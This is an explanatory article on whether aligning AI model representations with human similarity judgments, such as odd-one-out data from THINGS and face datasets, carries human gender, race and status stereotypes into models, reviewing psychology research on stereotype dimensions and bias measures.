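# Does aligning model representations to human judgments import human social biases?

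## Similarity judgments, model representations and social bias

Representational alignment is the degree to which an AI model represents things as similar when people judge them to be similar. Most people would group a fox with a cat sooner than with a starfish, so a model aligned with them on this point would represent the fox as closer to the cat. Psychologists have collected such judgments for decades, mainly to study how people organize what they know. Machine learning researchers now also train models on them to bring the models' similarities closer to human ones, and they call this training alignment too.

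People sort one another by social attributes such as gender, race, age and status, and they attach expectations to the groups. If someone judges a picture of a nurse to be more like a picture of a woman than a picture of a man, the expectation that nurses are women may enter the alignment target, which is the set of similarities the model is trained to match. Training could then strengthen the model's stereotype, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

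### Representations and cosine similarity

A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers a model uses to encode an item such as an image or a word. Items with similar lists count as alike. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists, divided by the product of their lengths. The length of a list here means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when the products add up to zero, and −1 when one list is a negative multiple of the other.

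An invented model represents each image with only two numbers. The first is high for furry, four-legged bodies and the second for rough, orange surfaces. The fox gets (3, 4), the cat (4, 0) and the starfish (0, 5). The cosine similarity is (3×4 + 4×0) / (5×4) = 0.6 for fox and cat, (3×0 + 4×5) / (5×5) = 0.8 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish. In this model, the fox is therefore more similar to the starfish than to the cat.

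Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning, but models do make this mistake. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the vision models Lampinen and Greff tested picked the cat, because those models rely more on background color and texture.

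### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the least similar, which marks the other two as the closest pair. Some trials are easy (cat, dog, candelabra) and some have no obvious answer (knife, table, candelabra). *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) points out that, unlike ratings on a scale such as 1 to 7, this task doesn't require participants to interpret a scale in the same way or to put a number on similarity. Researchers can still calculate a number by showing the same two items with many different third items and counting how often people choose the third item as the odd one out.

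In the experiment in *From photos to sketches*, participants received no instructions on strategy and could use any information that seemed relevant to them. The researchers left the task open to avoid imposing their own idea of similarity, but this also allows participants to judge by social attributes. If the three items are people, or things that people associate with men or women, participants can base their answers on gender, and the answers do not show which basis they used.

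For a model, researchers compute the three cosines, take the pair with the highest one, and count the remaining item as the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of trials on which that item matches the human choice. Guessing gives about 33%. The ceiling is far below 100% because people disagree with one another. When researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets of object images, the best accuracy any model could reach was about 67%, so 60% is a good score.

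### Comparing a model's similarities with people's

Representational similarity analysis compares all the pairs at once. Researchers make two tables with the same items along the top and down the side, one holding people's similarity for each pair and the other the model's. Each table repeats itself across the diagonal, so they keep one half of each, list its values in a column, and compute how far the two columns agree. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, from most to least similar. This works even though people's similarity is a share of trials and the model's is a cosine, because both put the pairs in an order.

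With invented human answers for the three animals, the comparison looks like this:

| Pair | People: share of trials kept together | Model: cosine | Model after halving its second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, cat | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Fox, starfish | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cat, starfish | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The original model swaps the top two pairs, and its rank correlation with people is 0.5. The last column shows a simple example of alignment, in which halving the weight on rough, orange surfaces puts the pairs in the human order and raises the correlation to 1. The new weight applies to every image the model encodes, including images nobody judged, so training on pictures of objects can also change how the model represents pictures of people.

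*Representational geometry* explains a practical advantage of comparing tables in brain research, which is that nobody has to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other. But the comparison reduces a whole structure to one number. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.55 between people and a widely used image classifier, then had to do separate work to learn what explained it. One dimension of the classifier's representations seemed to represent animals but was also high for cages and mesh.

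This is a serious limitation for studying social bias. The standard set of 1,854 object images contains about 1.7 million pairs. In a set that size, pairing ten occupations with sixteen gendered items would make up only 160 of them. All 160 could shift toward or away from a stereotype and the overall correlation would barely change, so a higher alignment score is not evidence that a model has become more or less stereotyped.

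### Why researchers align representations

The case for alignment starts from the observation that models often group images by texture, color or background, where people group them by kind. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits. Mahner and colleagues found more generally that people's choices depended mostly on what kind of thing an object was, while the networks relied more on visual properties.

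Better models do not automatically lose this tilt. Among the image models that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared in 2022, accuracy at classifying images had almost no correlation (0.099) with odd-one-out accuracy. Training data and objective affected odd-one-out accuracy, while size and architecture made essentially no difference. This is a reason to include human judgments in training. After training with a method called AligNet, which does this, the lizards moved toward the other animals, and models learned categories from a single labeled picture more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons.

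Alignment does help models, and it does so by making them copy human judgments. The AligNet paper cautions that human judgment has flaws and contradictions, and that "perfect alignment to human performance may not always be desirable".

### Which associations count as stereotyped

A stereotyped association links a social group to a trait, role or object, although the link does not follow from the meaning of either. A definitional association does follow from meaning. A mother is by definition a woman, so a good representation should put "mother" closer to "woman" than to "man", but nothing in the meaning of "nurse" refers to women. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) is based on this distinction. It also explains that the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" does not by itself show bias, because "nurse" is fairly close to "man" too,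 since all three words refer to human beings. A difference between the two distances does suggest bias.

An association can be stereotyped, in the sense used here, and still be statistically accurate. Most nurses in the United States are women, so the link between "nurse" and "woman" matches a fact about the workforce. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90. Other stereotyped associations match no fact about the world. For example, the same researchers found that European American names lay closer to pleasant words than African American names did.

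A representation can also get a group's average right while distorting its individual members. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, model stereotyping as moving each member p of a group toward one typical example c, to the position (1 − α)p + αc, where α ranges from 0 (nobody moves) to 1 (all members become identical). If c is the group's true average, that average does not change, but the differences between members shrink as α increases.

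None of this settles which associations are harmful. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argue in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of their paper, that prejudice differs from other learned regularities only in its bad consequences. If they are right, no calculation on the representation can identify the harmful associations without knowledge of the society in question.

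### The association score

Calculation can measure a link once someone has chosen it. Caliskan and colleagues give the formula:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the items in A − mean cosine of w with the items in B

Here w is the item under test, and A and B are sets of items that stand for two groups. If "nurse" has cosines of 0.50 with "woman" and 0.40 with "girl", against 0.36 with "man" and 0.24 with "boy", the means are 0.45 and 0.30, and the score is 0.15. A score of zero means that the item is equally close to both groups, whether it is near or far from them. The same formula works on images, with photographs of women and men as A and B, and on people's judgments, with the share of trials in place of the cosine.

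"Mother" would also score high, as it should, because its link is part of the word's definition. The formula does not distinguish definitional links from stereotyped ones, so the researcher has to do that when choosing what to test.

Raw scores can mislead when training stretches the whole space. If every cosine doubles its distance from the average, the score for "nurse" goes from 0.15 to 0.30 even though its position relative to the other occupations hasn't changed. Caliskan and colleagues therefore also report an effect size. They take the difference between the average scores of two sets of test items, such as technical and caring occupations, and divide it by the standard deviation of all the scores, so a uniform stretch cancels out.

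### Import, persistence and weakening

Suppose that an aligned model gives "nurse" a score of 0.15 toward women. If the model scored 0.05 before alignment, then alignment strengthened the stereotype, which counts as importing bias. If the earlier score was 0.15, alignment left unchanged a bias the model had already learned, and if it was 0.30, alignment halved the bias. The final score is the same in all three cases, so testing only the aligned model cannot distinguish them.

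The aligned model must be compared with the same model before alignment, on the same items. Two models with different training data can differ on "nurse" for reasons unrelated to human similarity judgments. The AligNet researchers used this before-and-after design to measure gains in accuracy. It would also help to train a second copy of the model for the same extra amount without the human judgments, as a control, since any extra training can shift a representation.

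Whether training on human judgments raises or lowers a model's bias score should depend on how the bias in those judgments compares with the model's own. If people link nurses with women more strongly than the model does, training will tend to raise the score. If the model's link is stronger, training will tend to lower it, so even biased judgments can in principle make a model less biased.

### Encoding a stereotype and acting on it

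All of these scores describe what a model encodes, not what a system does with the encoding. Caliskan and colleagues distinguish the two by calling harmful associations "stereotyped" and actions based on them "prejudiced". Abbasi and colleagues count a stereotyped representation as a harm in itself, whether or not any decision follows from it. They also show how it can affect decisions, by working out how the pull toward a typical example changes the coefficients of a regression fitted to the distorted data.

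Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical web search for a doctoral student in computer science, where two students' pages differ only in the names John and Mary. A search engine that uses word embeddings to estimate relevance could rank John's page higher, because computing terms are closer to male names in the embedding.

A bias encoded in a model's representations does not necessarily affect its behavior, though. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of the field, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, that greater representational alignment does not always produce more aligned behavior. Mahner and colleagues found many trials on which people and the network chose the same odd one out based on quite different properties. Over all trials, however, people and the network differed more in their choices than in their underlying representations.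 A small change in an association score could therefore have a large effect on a system's behavior or none at all, and measuring that effect requires testing the rankings, classifications or text the system produces.

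## How social attributes organize the way people group one another

Similarity judgments can introduce a stereotype into an alignment target only if people consider social attributes when judging who is alike. Psychologists have good evidence that people do, but they have disagreed about which attributes matter most. Two rival camps settled part of that disagreement by examining what happens when researchers average many people's answers, which is also how a dataset of judgments is usually made.

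### Warmth and competence

When people meet a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger means well and can act on those intentions. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, call these qualities warmth and competence, and argue that people judge whole groups by them too. Their stereotype content model predicts that people will see a group as competent if it has high status, and as cold if it competes with others for resources or position.

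Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of stereotype, each associated with its own emotion. The examples are from Fiske and colleagues and apply to the United States.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Pity: elderly people, housewives | Admiration: the middle class, one's own group |
| Low warmth | Contempt: welfare recipients | Envy: Asians, Jews, rich people, career women |

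Nine samples of participants rated groups that differed in gender, ethnicity, race, class, age and disability. Many of the stereotypes were mixed, high on competence and low on warmth or the reverse. Higher-status groups were rated as more competent and competing groups as less warm, as the model predicts. Fiske and colleagues think mixed stereotypes are common because they help to justify the existing order. Seeing successful groups as competent makes their success look deserved, and praising subordinate groups for their warmth rewards them for not making trouble.

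Mixed stereotypes also make bias harder to measure. A test that only compares closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, like the one Caliskan and colleagues ran on names, could show no bias in a representation that puts elderly people close to "kind" and far from "capable".

### A rival account from free similarity judgments

In studies of the stereotype content model, researchers asked participants to rate groups on scales related to warmth and competence. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) objected in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups* that such ratings cannot show which dimensions people use when they are free to choose.

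In their alternative, they first asked people to spontaneously name the types of people that make up society. Other participants then judged how similar the most frequently named groups were, on any basis they liked. They might place doctors close to bankers if they think about competence but far apart if they think about warmth. The odd-one-out task also lets participants choose the basis for judging similarity.

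The researchers averaged the answers for each pair of groups and drew a two-dimensional map on which similar groups lay close together. To find out what the directions on the map meant, they had new participants rate the groups on more than twenty scales, which a statistical analysis condensed into three dimensions:

- agency or socioeconomic success, from powerless and poor to powerful and wealthy
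- beliefs, from traditional and conservative to modern and liberal
- communion, from cold and untrustworthy to warm and trustworthy, which is close to what Fiske and colleagues call warmth

For each dimension, they rotated a line around the center of the map until the groups' positions along it matched the ratings as closely as possible. The average correlation was 0.84 for agency and 0.88 for beliefs, but only 0.21 for communion. Communion instead correlated at 0.58 with closeness to the center, so people tended to see groups with middling status and beliefs as warmer than groups at the extremes.

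From seven studies with 4,451 participants, Koch and colleagues (2016) concluded that people organize groups first by agency and then by beliefs, and that communion is a by-product of the two. They called this the ABC model. If they were right, people do not spontaneously organize groups by communion, the dimension that the stereotype content model puts first.

### How the two camps tested their dispute

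Proponents of both models then jointly designed and interpreted eight studies, reported in *Groups' warmth is a personal matter* (Koch, Imhoff and colleagues, 2020). They suspected that averaging ratings across people had hidden the role of warmth. If one person gives men a warmth of 0 and women 100, and another person does the reverse, both groups average 50. The averages show no difference in warmth, even though both people relied on it to distinguish the groups.

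In the first four studies, 715 people in the United States, Germany, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and South Africa rated groups from their own society. Each person rated every group twice on a single dimension, which let the researchers separate stable personal opinions from inconsistency. They could then calculate how much of the variation in ratings was shared, meaning that raters agreed on how the groups differed, and how much was personal, meaning that the differences were particular to one rater.

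| Sample | Agency: shared / personal | Beliefs: shared / personal | Communion: shared / personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% / 28% | 46% / 38% | 16% / 47% |
| Germany | 55% / 31% | 54% / 26% | 17% / 42% |
| Tamil Nadu | 36% / 37% | 13% / 43% | 6% / 55% |
| South Africa | 30% / 35% | 31% / 35% | 10% / 48% |

People agreed least about communion in all four places, and the researchers ran two more studies to find out why. Among 291 Americans, a group's estimated communion rose from 3.2 on a ten-point scale when raters saw its beliefs as opposite to their own to 5.7 when they saw them as the same. But this could simply be because people assume that the groups they like agree with them. So in the second study, some participants first named four groups they did not belong to, ranging from downright traditional to downright modern, and then rated how warm these groups were. Here the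 estimates rose from 2.4 to 7.2 with similarity in beliefs. Other participants started by naming trustworthy and untrustworthy groups. Trustworthiness also affected how similar they thought the groups' beliefs were to their own, but the effect was smaller. People do seem to infer warmth from similarity to themselves and, to a lesser degree, similarity from warmth.

The last two studies returned to the original question. A total of 389 Americans arranged 30 groups on a screen, placing similar groups close together, and then rated the same groups on all three dimensions. In the first of the two studies, averaging everyone's maps and ratings before comparing them, as in the earlier work, gave correlations of 0.89 for agency, 0.97 for beliefs and 0.59 for communion. Comparing each person's map with their own ratings and then averaging the results gave 0.49, 0.54 and 0.46. All three are lower,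 probably because one person's answers are noisier than an average, but communion fell the least and ended up close to the other two. The second study showed the same change.

Proponents of the ABC model conceded that people spontaneously use warmth to judge how similar groups are, and proponents of the stereotype content model conceded the same for beliefs. The agreement covers only the dimensions they measured, and Koch and colleagues (2020) note that people may also use others, such as youthfulness, attractiveness and foreignness.

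Neither camp was concerned with what the result means for alignment, but it implies that an alignment target that pools many people's answers should preserve the stereotypes they share, especially about status, and cancel out many of their private likes and dislikes. How much cancels out depends on who the annotators are. If people see groups that resemble them as warmer, annotators who mostly share a political outlook or social class will lean the same way, and averaging will keep their preference.

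### Famous people and strangers

Judgments about groups may not carry over to judgments about individuals. Kim, Young and Anzellotti (2022), in *Exploring the Representational Structure of Trait Knowledge Using Perceived Similarity Judgments*, examined which traits matter when people judge how similar two individuals are. For famous people, they used existing ratings of 60 celebrities. Some participants had rated the celebrities on one of 13 traits, and others had rated how similar two celebrities were overall. Across 900 pairs, Kim and colleagues tested how well the difference between two celebrities' average ratings on each trait predicted their overall dissimilarity.

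Two celebrities might seem alike because both are American actresses. The researchers therefore recorded whether the members of each pair shared a gender, race, nationality and industry, and calculated partial correlations, which measure the link that remains after allowing for these four facts. The partial correlation was about 0.40 for intelligence, 0.38 for experience (the capacity to feel), 0.37 for dominance and 0.32 for competence. It was weaker for trustworthiness (0.19) and warmth (0.09). Dominance, at 0.37, accounts for only about 13% of the variation that the four facts leave unexplained.

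Participants also judged two celebrities more similar if they worked in the same industry (a partial correlation of 0.40), shared a race (0.27) or shared a gender (0.15). Nationality, the fourth fact, made no detectable difference. These results come from a model that included all four facts and all 13 traits, in which race was about as important as dominance (also 0.27).

The traits overlap, so each of these figures depends on what else is in the model. A gap in competence predicted dissimilarity on its own, but its partial correlation was slightly negative when the model also included intelligence and the other traits. Kim and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the single-trait models.

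Participants also judged strangers, after reading one sentence about something each had done, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen or losing their temper at a barista. Whether two strangers' acts were of the same moral kind explained 72% of the variation in judged similarity. The traits that best predicted similarity on their own were agreeableness, conscientiousness, attractiveness, warmth and trustworthiness. Most of these concern goodwill, whereas the best predictors for celebrities mostly concerned power and ability. Among pairs of strangers who had both behaved well, all 13 traits together explained only 18% of the variation.

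Part of this contrast comes from the materials. Of the 300 behaviors, 240 were clearly moral or immoral, and participants had little other information to judge by. The researchers also left names and faces out of the similarity task because they worried that participants would give facial likeness too much weight. Their results therefore don't show how much race and gender affect how similar strangers seem. Datasets of face photographs have the opposite limitation, since annotators see the face and know nothing about the person's conduct.

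### How race can shift perceived gender

Kim and colleagues entered race and gender into their models as separate variables, but people do not perceive them independently. In *Race is Gendered*, Johnson, Freeman and Pauker (2012) asked 77 students to classify computer-generated faces as male or female. The faces were midway between male and female, and each came in five versions, from Black through white to Asian. Each step toward the Asian end raised the odds of a "female" answer by about 25%, so the odds were 2.4 times as high for the most Asian faces as for the most Black ones. Overall, only 34% of answers were "female".

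There are two plausible explanations. First, Black faces may share some features with men's faces on average, and the software would reproduce any such overlap because it builds faces from measured differences between groups. Second, the stereotypes may overlap. Johnson and colleagues point to earlier research in which the stereotypes of both Black people and men included "aggressive", "dominant" and "athletic", while those of both Asians and women included "shy" and "soft-spoken". Their further experiments supported both explanations.

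Stolier and Freeman (2016), in *Neural pattern similarity reveals the inherent intersection of social categories*, tried to isolate the role of stereotypes. Participants saw faces that varied in gender, race and expression (angry or happy). They categorized each face as quickly as possible by moving a computer mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two labels in the upper corners. A participant who correctly chooses "female" for a Black woman may first drift toward "male", and the size of the drift indicates how strongly the wrong category came to mind.

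A separate group of participants marked which of 96 traits were stereotypical of men, women, Black people, white people, Asians, angry people and happy people. Stolier and Freeman then used representational similarity analysis to compare how much each of the 21 pairs of categories overlapped in stereotyped traits with how much it overlapped in perception, as calculated from the mouse movements. The rank correlation was 0.47. Pairs with similar stereotypes, such as Black and male, also tended to overlap more in perception.

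Stolier and Freeman attribute the blurring to feedback between categories and stereotypes. When someone looks at a Black woman's face, its features start to activate the category "Black". This activates the stereotype "aggressive", which is also a stereotype of men and so partly activates "male". Activation passes back and forth until the evidence for "female" outweighs the evidence for "male", usually within a fraction of a second.

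The faces in the first experiment may themselves have looked alike, so in a second one, with 26 participants, the researchers matched the faces for brightness and contrast and controlled for three computational measures of visual similarity. A participant's own stereotype ratings still predicted their mouse movements, even after allowing for the group's average ratings. Brain scans showed a corresponding overlap in the right fusiform gyrus, which is involved in perceiving faces, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which may supply expectations about them.

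This evidence is suggestive, and the samples were small. The first experiment had 17 participants, and everyone in the second was white. Stolier and Freeman measured stereotypes but did not manipulate them, so they cannot be sure that the stereotypes caused the blurring. Their three visual measures may also miss some similarities between faces. The behavioral effect does not depend on computer-generated faces. In *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes*, a study of 249 children and adults, participants who sorted photographs were slower to categorize a woman as a woman if she was Black than if she was white or Asian.

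If similarity judgments contain the same overlap, an alignment target could place Black women closer to men than it places white or Asian women. Tests that measure gender bias averaged over race, or racial bias averaged over gender, would not detect this.

### Knowledge, endorsement and visible difference

Suppose an annotator sees pictures of a nurse, a woman and a man, and groups the nurse with the woman. The annotator may endorse the stereotype that nursing suits women, or may know that others make this link without agreeing with them. Or the nurse in the picture may be a woman, in which case the annotator has matched two people of the same gender without using a stereotype.

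Much of the evidence above is compatible with the last of these. Many of the groups that Koch and colleagues' participants arranged have names that describe their position, such as "rich", "poor", "liberals" and "conservatives". Anyone who knows what the words mean will put the rich far from the poor, so this association is definitional. Similarly, when people judge two celebrities more alike because the two share a race, they may be responding only to that fact. Kim and colleagues' trait results are harder to explain this way, because dominance and intelligence are impressions, and they predicted similarity even among people matched on the four recorded facts.

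The studies of stereotypes mostly measure whether people know a stereotype, not whether they believe it. Fiske and colleagues set out to study the stereotypes that a culture shares. In their first experiment, Stolier and Freeman asked raters for the stereotypes a typical American would hold, so that embarrassment would not distort the answers. In the second, participants rated how stereotypical each trait was, which again doesn't show whether they believed it. The ratings that predicted mouse movements therefore measured knowledge of stereotypes, which the participants may or may not have accepted. This fits the research that Freeman (2024) reviews in *Social categorization*, which found that placing a person in a category automatically activates the related stereotypes, though only under certain conditions.

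The two camps' joint studies come closest to measuring endorsement, because they asked raters for their own views of each group's members. The warmth ratings in particular look like personal evaluations, because they closely followed the group's similarity to the rater. But raters who gave homeless people a low rating for agency may have been judging their circumstances rather than their abilities.

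When people use a dimension to judge similarity, they are therefore attending to it, but they may not endorse a stereotype about it. If the difference is visible or part of a word's meaning, they may not be drawing on a stereotype at all. To separate these possibilities, a study would need to measure how alike the items look and have the same people judge similarity, report their own beliefs and report the beliefs they think others hold. Stolier and Freeman's second experiment included most of these measures but not participants' own beliefs.

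Whether annotators endorse an association makes no difference to a model trained on their answers, because an association they know but reject can enter the training target as easily as one they accept. Recruiting only unprejudiced annotators might therefore achieve little. It matters far more whether annotators grouped two items by a stereotype or by a visible feature, because only the stereotype would count as bias if the model learned it.

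### Differences between cultures

The broad dimensions appear in many countries. Fiske and colleagues cite an analysis of national stereotypes in Central and Eastern Europe in which 37 of 58 were mixed, combining competence with coldness or incompetence with warmth. Koch and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in more than 20 countries that found the same curved relation between status and warmth, with middle-status groups seen as the warmest.

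The groups to which people apply the dimensions vary much more. When asked to name the groups in their society, Americans most often said Blacks, whites and the poor, while Germans said students, children and the employed. Participants in Tamil Nadu named mostly castes, such as Gounder and Chettiar, and those in South Africa named mostly ethnic groups, such as Zulu and Xhosa. Only Americans named women and men often enough for those groups to make the list. These differences suggest that the categories people think of first depend on where they live, though people outside the United States may still notice gender when they look at a person.

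In Tamil Nadu, agreement between raters accounted for only 13% of the variation in ratings of beliefs, compared with 46% in the United States and 54% in Germany. The Tamil Nadu figure was not clearly higher than the one for communion. A map averaged over raters in Tamil Nadu might therefore show little trace of beliefs as a dimension, even though it stands out on the American map.

Psychologists disagree about why the dimensions recur. Fiske and colleagues trace them to what people everywhere need to know about others. Stolier (2019), in *Conceptual associations guide social inference*, argues that they could instead arise from associations each person has learned, such as a belief that kind people tend to be intelligent. In his experiments, people who held such a belief more strongly also judged kind-looking faces to be more intelligent. He accepts that common needs may shape what people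 learn, so both views can explain why the dimensions are widespread. The views differ over variation between people. Stolier treats this variation as a real difference in how people see others, but under a theory of fixed dimensions, it would be mostly noise.

The joint studies cannot show how widely people across cultures use the dimensions spontaneously. Participants in all four countries rated groups on scales the researchers supplied, but only Americans arranged groups freely by similarity. The studies did not test whether people in Tamil Nadu would arrange castes by status, beliefs or something else.

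## What the judgment datasets contain

The psychologists in these studies set out to learn how people see one another, while alignment researchers mostly rely on judgments collected for a different purpose. THINGS, the dataset behind AligNet, records how people compare everyday objects such as tools, animals and food. Another dataset records how people compare faces. Nobody asked the annotators to sort by gender, race or age, but gender shows up in the object comparisons and all three show up in the face comparisons.

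### Recovering dimensions from choices

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 kinds of object in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They told the 12,340 participants to focus on the object but gave no hint of what should make an object the odd one out.

With 1,854 objects there are 1.06 billion possible trios, so even 4.7 million judgments cover less than half a percent of them. Each pair of objects came up about eight times, usually with a different third object. Eight answers are too few to estimate a single pair's similarity reliably, so the researchers fitted a model that describes all the objects by the same limited set of properties. Judgments about one pair then also inform the estimates for others.

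The model gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the number there is the object's score on it. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their lists, which is the cosine formula without the division by length. From the three similarities in a trio, the model predicts how likely people are to keep objects i and j together when the third object is k:

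P(i and j together) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

Here exp is the exponential function, which turns every similarity into a positive number and gives larger similarities a larger share.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how a social attribute can affect a choice. An oven scores 1 on both "metallic" and "feminine", a wrench scores 1 only on "metallic", and a lipstick scores 1 only on "feminine".

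| Pair kept together | Similarity | Probability | Probability without the feminine dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven, wrench | 1 | 42% | 58% |
| Oven, lipstick | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| Wrench, lipstick | 0 | 16% | 21% |

The feminine dimension doubles the chance that people pair the oven with the lipstick.

To find the real numbers, a computer starts with 90 dimensions of random values and adjusts them step by step to make the choices people made more probable. A penalty on the sum of all entries pushes each entry toward zero unless it helps predict choices. The resulting lists are sparse, meaning most objects score close to zero on any given dimension. Hebart and colleagues dropped every dimension on which no object reached 0.1. They ran the procedure from 72 random starting points and kept the most reliable result, which had 66 dimensions. On trials left out of the fitting, it predicted 64.1%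 of choices, against a ceiling of about 68% set by disagreement between people.

Excluding negative values makes the dimensions easier to interpret, because an object either has some amount of a property or scores zero. It also means that a single dimension can't run from masculine to feminine, so each would need its own.

### The feminine dimension in THINGS

The fitting procedure scores objects on unnamed dimensions, so someone has to name each dimension by looking at the objects that score high on it and deciding what they have in common. *VICE* (2022), which presents a related method, notes that participants could coherently label the 49 dimensions in an earlier version of the model.

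The names of the dimensions still involve interpretation. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls one dimension "disgusting or slimy". *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart), a study of how the brain responds to the 66 dimensions, calls the same one "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting". Both papers call another dimension "feminine (stereotypical)". The word "stereotypical" is a judgment by whoever named the dimension, since the annotators only picked odd ones out.

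The full list that E and colleagues give also includes a masculine counterpart, "masculine (stereotypical)", but it is much less prominent. Hebart and colleagues sorted the 66 dimensions by total weight, the sum of all the objects' scores. The feminine dimension comes 29th and the masculine one 65th.

One possible reason is that people sort masculine objects into other categories. For *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024), annotators marked which of 600 kinds of object people stereotypically associate with men or with women. Of the 20 objects they most agreed on for men, 12 are sports gear, tools or weapons, such as footballs, hammers and rifles. THINGS has a separate dimension for each of these three categories. The list for women includes lipstick, perfume, handbags and necklaces, which may have less in common apart from who uses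 them. If so, the judgments could contain a masculine stereotype under a name like "tools".

Contier and colleagues sorted the THINGS objects into categories and picked the dimension that best identified each category. The supplement to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* lists 50 categories and the 30 dimensions picked for them. These include the feminine dimension but not the masculine one, and the categories give a clue to which objects score high on the feminine dimension. "Women's clothing" is the most likely match because it is the only category defined by gender, though jewelry and clothing accessories are also listed. There is no category for men's clothing, which may be why the masculine dimension is missing.

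The feminine dimension probably determines only a small share of the judgments. It can make two objects more similar only if both score above zero on it. If 100 of the 1,854 objects scored high, fewer than one in a hundred random trios would contain two of them, or about 39,000 of the 4.7 million judgments. It could still have a strong effect within those trios.

E and colleagues use a calculation that could replace this guess with a count. For each trial, they remove one dimension at a time, as in the last column of the table above, and record how much the probability of the actual choice changes. They treat the dimension whose removal causes the largest change as the main reason for the choice. Counting the trials where this is the feminine dimension would show how often it was decisive.

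For most dimensions, the pattern of brain activity was similar in all three people Contier and colleagues scanned, but the pattern for the feminine dimension did not replicate well. This might mean that the dimension depends more on what people know about objects than on how the objects look. However, the pattern for "foot/walking-related" did not replicate well either, and three people are too few to be sure.

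### Judgments of faces

*A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) aims to describe how faces vary without assigning people to a race or gender. Its dataset contains 638,180 odd-one-out judgments of 4,921 faces from 1,645 annotators. The instructions were to judge by how the people looked and to ignore differences in pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background.

They trained an image network to give each face a list of numbers, using the same formula for the probability of a choice and a similar penalty to keep the lists sparse. Because the network computes the numbers from the picture, it can also encode faces that nobody judged. They kept 22 dimensions, but 8 of these nearly duplicated another dimension and five training runs gave about 27 on average, so 22 isn't a count of the ways in which people compare faces.

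To interpret the dimensions, the researchers ordered the faces by their score on each one and asked 84 annotators to describe what changed along the row. They sorted more than 700 descriptions into 35 topics and compared these with the output of networks trained to recognize facial attributes. Eight of the names they chose match common demographic labels: male, female, black, white, east asian, south asian, elderly and young. Others describe the face or hair, such as wide face, long face, balding and facial hair.

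The annotators' judgments thus reflected the categories, even though the task did not ask for them. On six collections of labeled photographs, the dimensions identified attributes such as gender about as well as networks trained on labels. Faces that people in other studies had rated as more typical of a gender or race also tended to score higher on the matching dimension. A model that learns to predict these judgments will therefore learn the categories too.

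### How the items and instructions shape the result

The demographic dimensions partly reflect how Andrews and colleagues chose the faces. They divided a large collection of Flickr photographs into 56 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, as estimated by software or by earlier annotators, and drew at random from each group with equal probability. This ensured that the faces differed in these respects. If all the photographs had shown young white men, the annotators would have had to find other differences. The researchers acknowledge that their method can find only dimensions that are present in the pictures and that people notice.

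The effect of the items is even clearer in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which applied the same kind of analysis to 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". If a target built from such pictures shows no gender bias, this may only be because the pictures gave people little reason to think of gender.

THINGS falls between the materials and the faces. Its objects are things that American English has common words for, and the judgments used a single photograph of each. If the photographed bicycle were pink, we could not tell from the data whether people find bicycles feminine or were reacting to the color.

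Judgments of words avoid this problem. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports on 1.3 million judgments of 1,388 nouns, which gave 50 dimensions. Similarities calculated from words correlated at 0.83 with those from pictures, so most of the structure does not depend on the particular photographs. This overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the few gendered pairs agree as closely.

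An attribute can still affect annotators' judgments when they are told to ignore it. Two of the 22 face dimensions were "smiling expression" and "neutral expression", although the annotators had instructions to ignore expression. Andrews and colleagues conclude that some did not always comply. A smile also changes the shape of the mouth and cheeks, so others may have taken it into account without noticing. An instruction to ignore gender or race could fail in the same way, and researchers who trusted it would wrongly believe they had removed the attribute.

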